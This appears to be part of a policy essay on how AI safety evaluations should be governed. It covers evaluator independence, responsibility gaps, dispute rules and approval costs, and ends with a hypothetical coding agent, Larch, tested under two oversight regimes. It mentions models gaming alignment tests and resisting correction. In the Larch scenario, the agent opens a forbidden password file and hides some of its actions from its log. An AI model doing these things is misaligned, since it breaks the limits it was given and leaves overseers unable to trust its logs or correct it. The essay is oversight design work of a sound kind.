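Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. This fits well with a staged test plan, which already needs a claim that a test could prove false.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing verification and auditing before the science can support them. Developers rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests because it learned to do so in training. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that many researchers can debate it and work out what the standards should be.

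Both approaches have a place because the claims differ. An evaluator with access to the logs can check the claim that "every internal agent ran under a monitor in October", but no accepted test can settle the claim that "this model would not resist correction". If a plan treats the second claim like the first, its pass mark will look more certain than the science justifies. For claims like the second, the evaluator should report the evidence and explain its reasoning, and whoever makes the release decision should take responsibility for the judgement.

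### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to write a lenient test plan. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a similar incentive in a two-year experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

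The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also simpler to measure than a model's willingness to deceive. This difference makes the problem more worrying for AI, because a lenient evaluator can choose an easier test instead of falsifying a number.

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. The researchers said that evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. The second condition is a problem for Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic also chose as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic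 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it recently raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources. This removes one source of pressure, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an independently funded evaluator needs the developer to give it access. A company that disliked one report could give the evaluator less access next time or invite a different evaluator.

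A better arrangement would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators from an approved list. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a milder version in which a public body negotiates access on the evaluator's behalf and so sees the contract. With so few qualified evaluators, random assignment could send a biologist to examine a coding agent, so the public body would have to match evaluators to the work. The shortage is a reason to start with a few important gates, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose their evaluators permanently.

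### When nobody is responsible

Dividing the roles can also leave gaps in responsibility. After a disaster, the developer might truthfully say that the evaluator found no problem, the evaluator that the harm was outside its scope, and the regulator that it approved only the plan. Such gaps opened between Boeing and its regulator during the certification of the 737 MAX.

One remedy is to divide the work but have one named person or body make the decision at each gate, after everyone else has stated in writing what they checked and what they left out. The developer should also remain liable for harm, whoever ran the tests. If approval removed that liability, developers would have less reason to mention a problem that the regulator had missed. In a recent effort to hold a developer to account, California sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro, over what the state's attorney general described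 as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the Hugging Face incident.

The plan also needs to specify in advance how disagreements will be resolved. METR and Anthropic agreed about the level of catastrophic risk, but METR thought an early-warning threshold might already have been crossed. If crossing it had triggered a pause, someone would have had to decide whose judgment counted. A simple rule would treat a threshold as crossed whenever either side can't rule it out, and allow an appeal to a third party within a fixed number of days. This would cause some needless delays, but it would keep the developer from winning every dispute by default.

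### Whether approval protects large companies

The fixed costs of approval weigh more heavily on small companies. If preparing an application costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. An established company may welcome rules that future competitors can't afford to follow. It also has more staff to negotiate with regulators, and its methods may become the official ones simply because they came first.

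The usual reply is to require approval only for the most capable models, as *Certified Safe* does, because few small companies can afford to train them. That works at first, but the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, and in a few years a small company may cross a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today. Raising the threshold every year would protect small companies but not the public, since a model that can help make a weapon is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train.

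Public money could reduce the conflict. A government could pay for the held-back tests and the evaluators' time for small applicants, much as small companies can use EU sandboxes without charge. Applicants could also reuse evidence from someone else's tests of a base model and test only their own changes. They would still face some costs and delay, and whether these are justified depends on the harm being prevented. A month's delay is easier to justify for preventing help with a biological attack than for preventing faulty spreadsheets.

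Power can become concentrated among evaluators too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the tests of both. Having a second evaluator repeat a few of the most important tests would help reveal such errors and show developers that they can't prepare for only one evaluator.

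### Larch under two arrangements

Larch, the coding agent in the specimen plan, must complete 400 simulated tasks before a trial with 40 programmers. In the first arrangement below, the developer approves the plan and judges the result, while an embedded evaluator tests Larch within an agreed scope and can publish. In the second, the developer proposes the plan, a regulator approves it and decides whether the trial can begin, and an outside tester chosen by the regulator writes and runs the 100 held-back tasks.

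The developer's first draft leaves out the tasks with hidden instructions, because the programmers will work only on the company's own code. The evaluator points out that this code includes comments copied from public projects. Later, Larch completes 310 repairs but breaks the plan's rule by opening one file of fake passwords.

| Decision | The developer decides and the evaluator publishes | The regulator decides |
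|---|---|---|
| Hidden-instruction tasks are missing from the plan | The evaluator can test for the problem if its scope allows, and report the omission | The regulator refuses to approve the plan until the developer adds the tasks |
| Larch opens one password file | The developer can call it a fluke and start the trial | Larch stays in simulation until it passes with new held-back tasks |
| An exploratory test finds that Larch hides some of its actions from the log | The developer decides whether the finding matters | The regulator can delay the trial while someone investigates |
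| The developer wants to install new weights during the trial | The developer can decide that the change is minor | The developer has to repeat all 400 tasks first, as the plan requires |
| Larch damages a live project | The developer stops the trial at once | The developer stops the trial at once, without waiting for the regulator |

The evaluator's right to publish may still influence the first developer, which won't want customers to read that it ignored its own pass mark. But that pressure is weaker because the trial, at 17 tasks per programmer, could be over in two or three weeks, before the evaluator has finished its report and the developer has reviewed it for secrets.

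The second arrangement can cause delays even when everyone behaves well. A version of Larch that opens a password file only once in 10,000 tasks would still have about a 4% chance of doing so at least once in the 400 runs, and would then have to repeat the stage. Even if each run lasted the full two hours, 40 computers could finish them all in 20 hours. The tester would need more time to write new held-back tasks, and a slow regulator could take longer than both. The plan should therefore set a deadline for the regulator's decision and let the developer appeal if the regulator misses it, while Larch remains in simulation.
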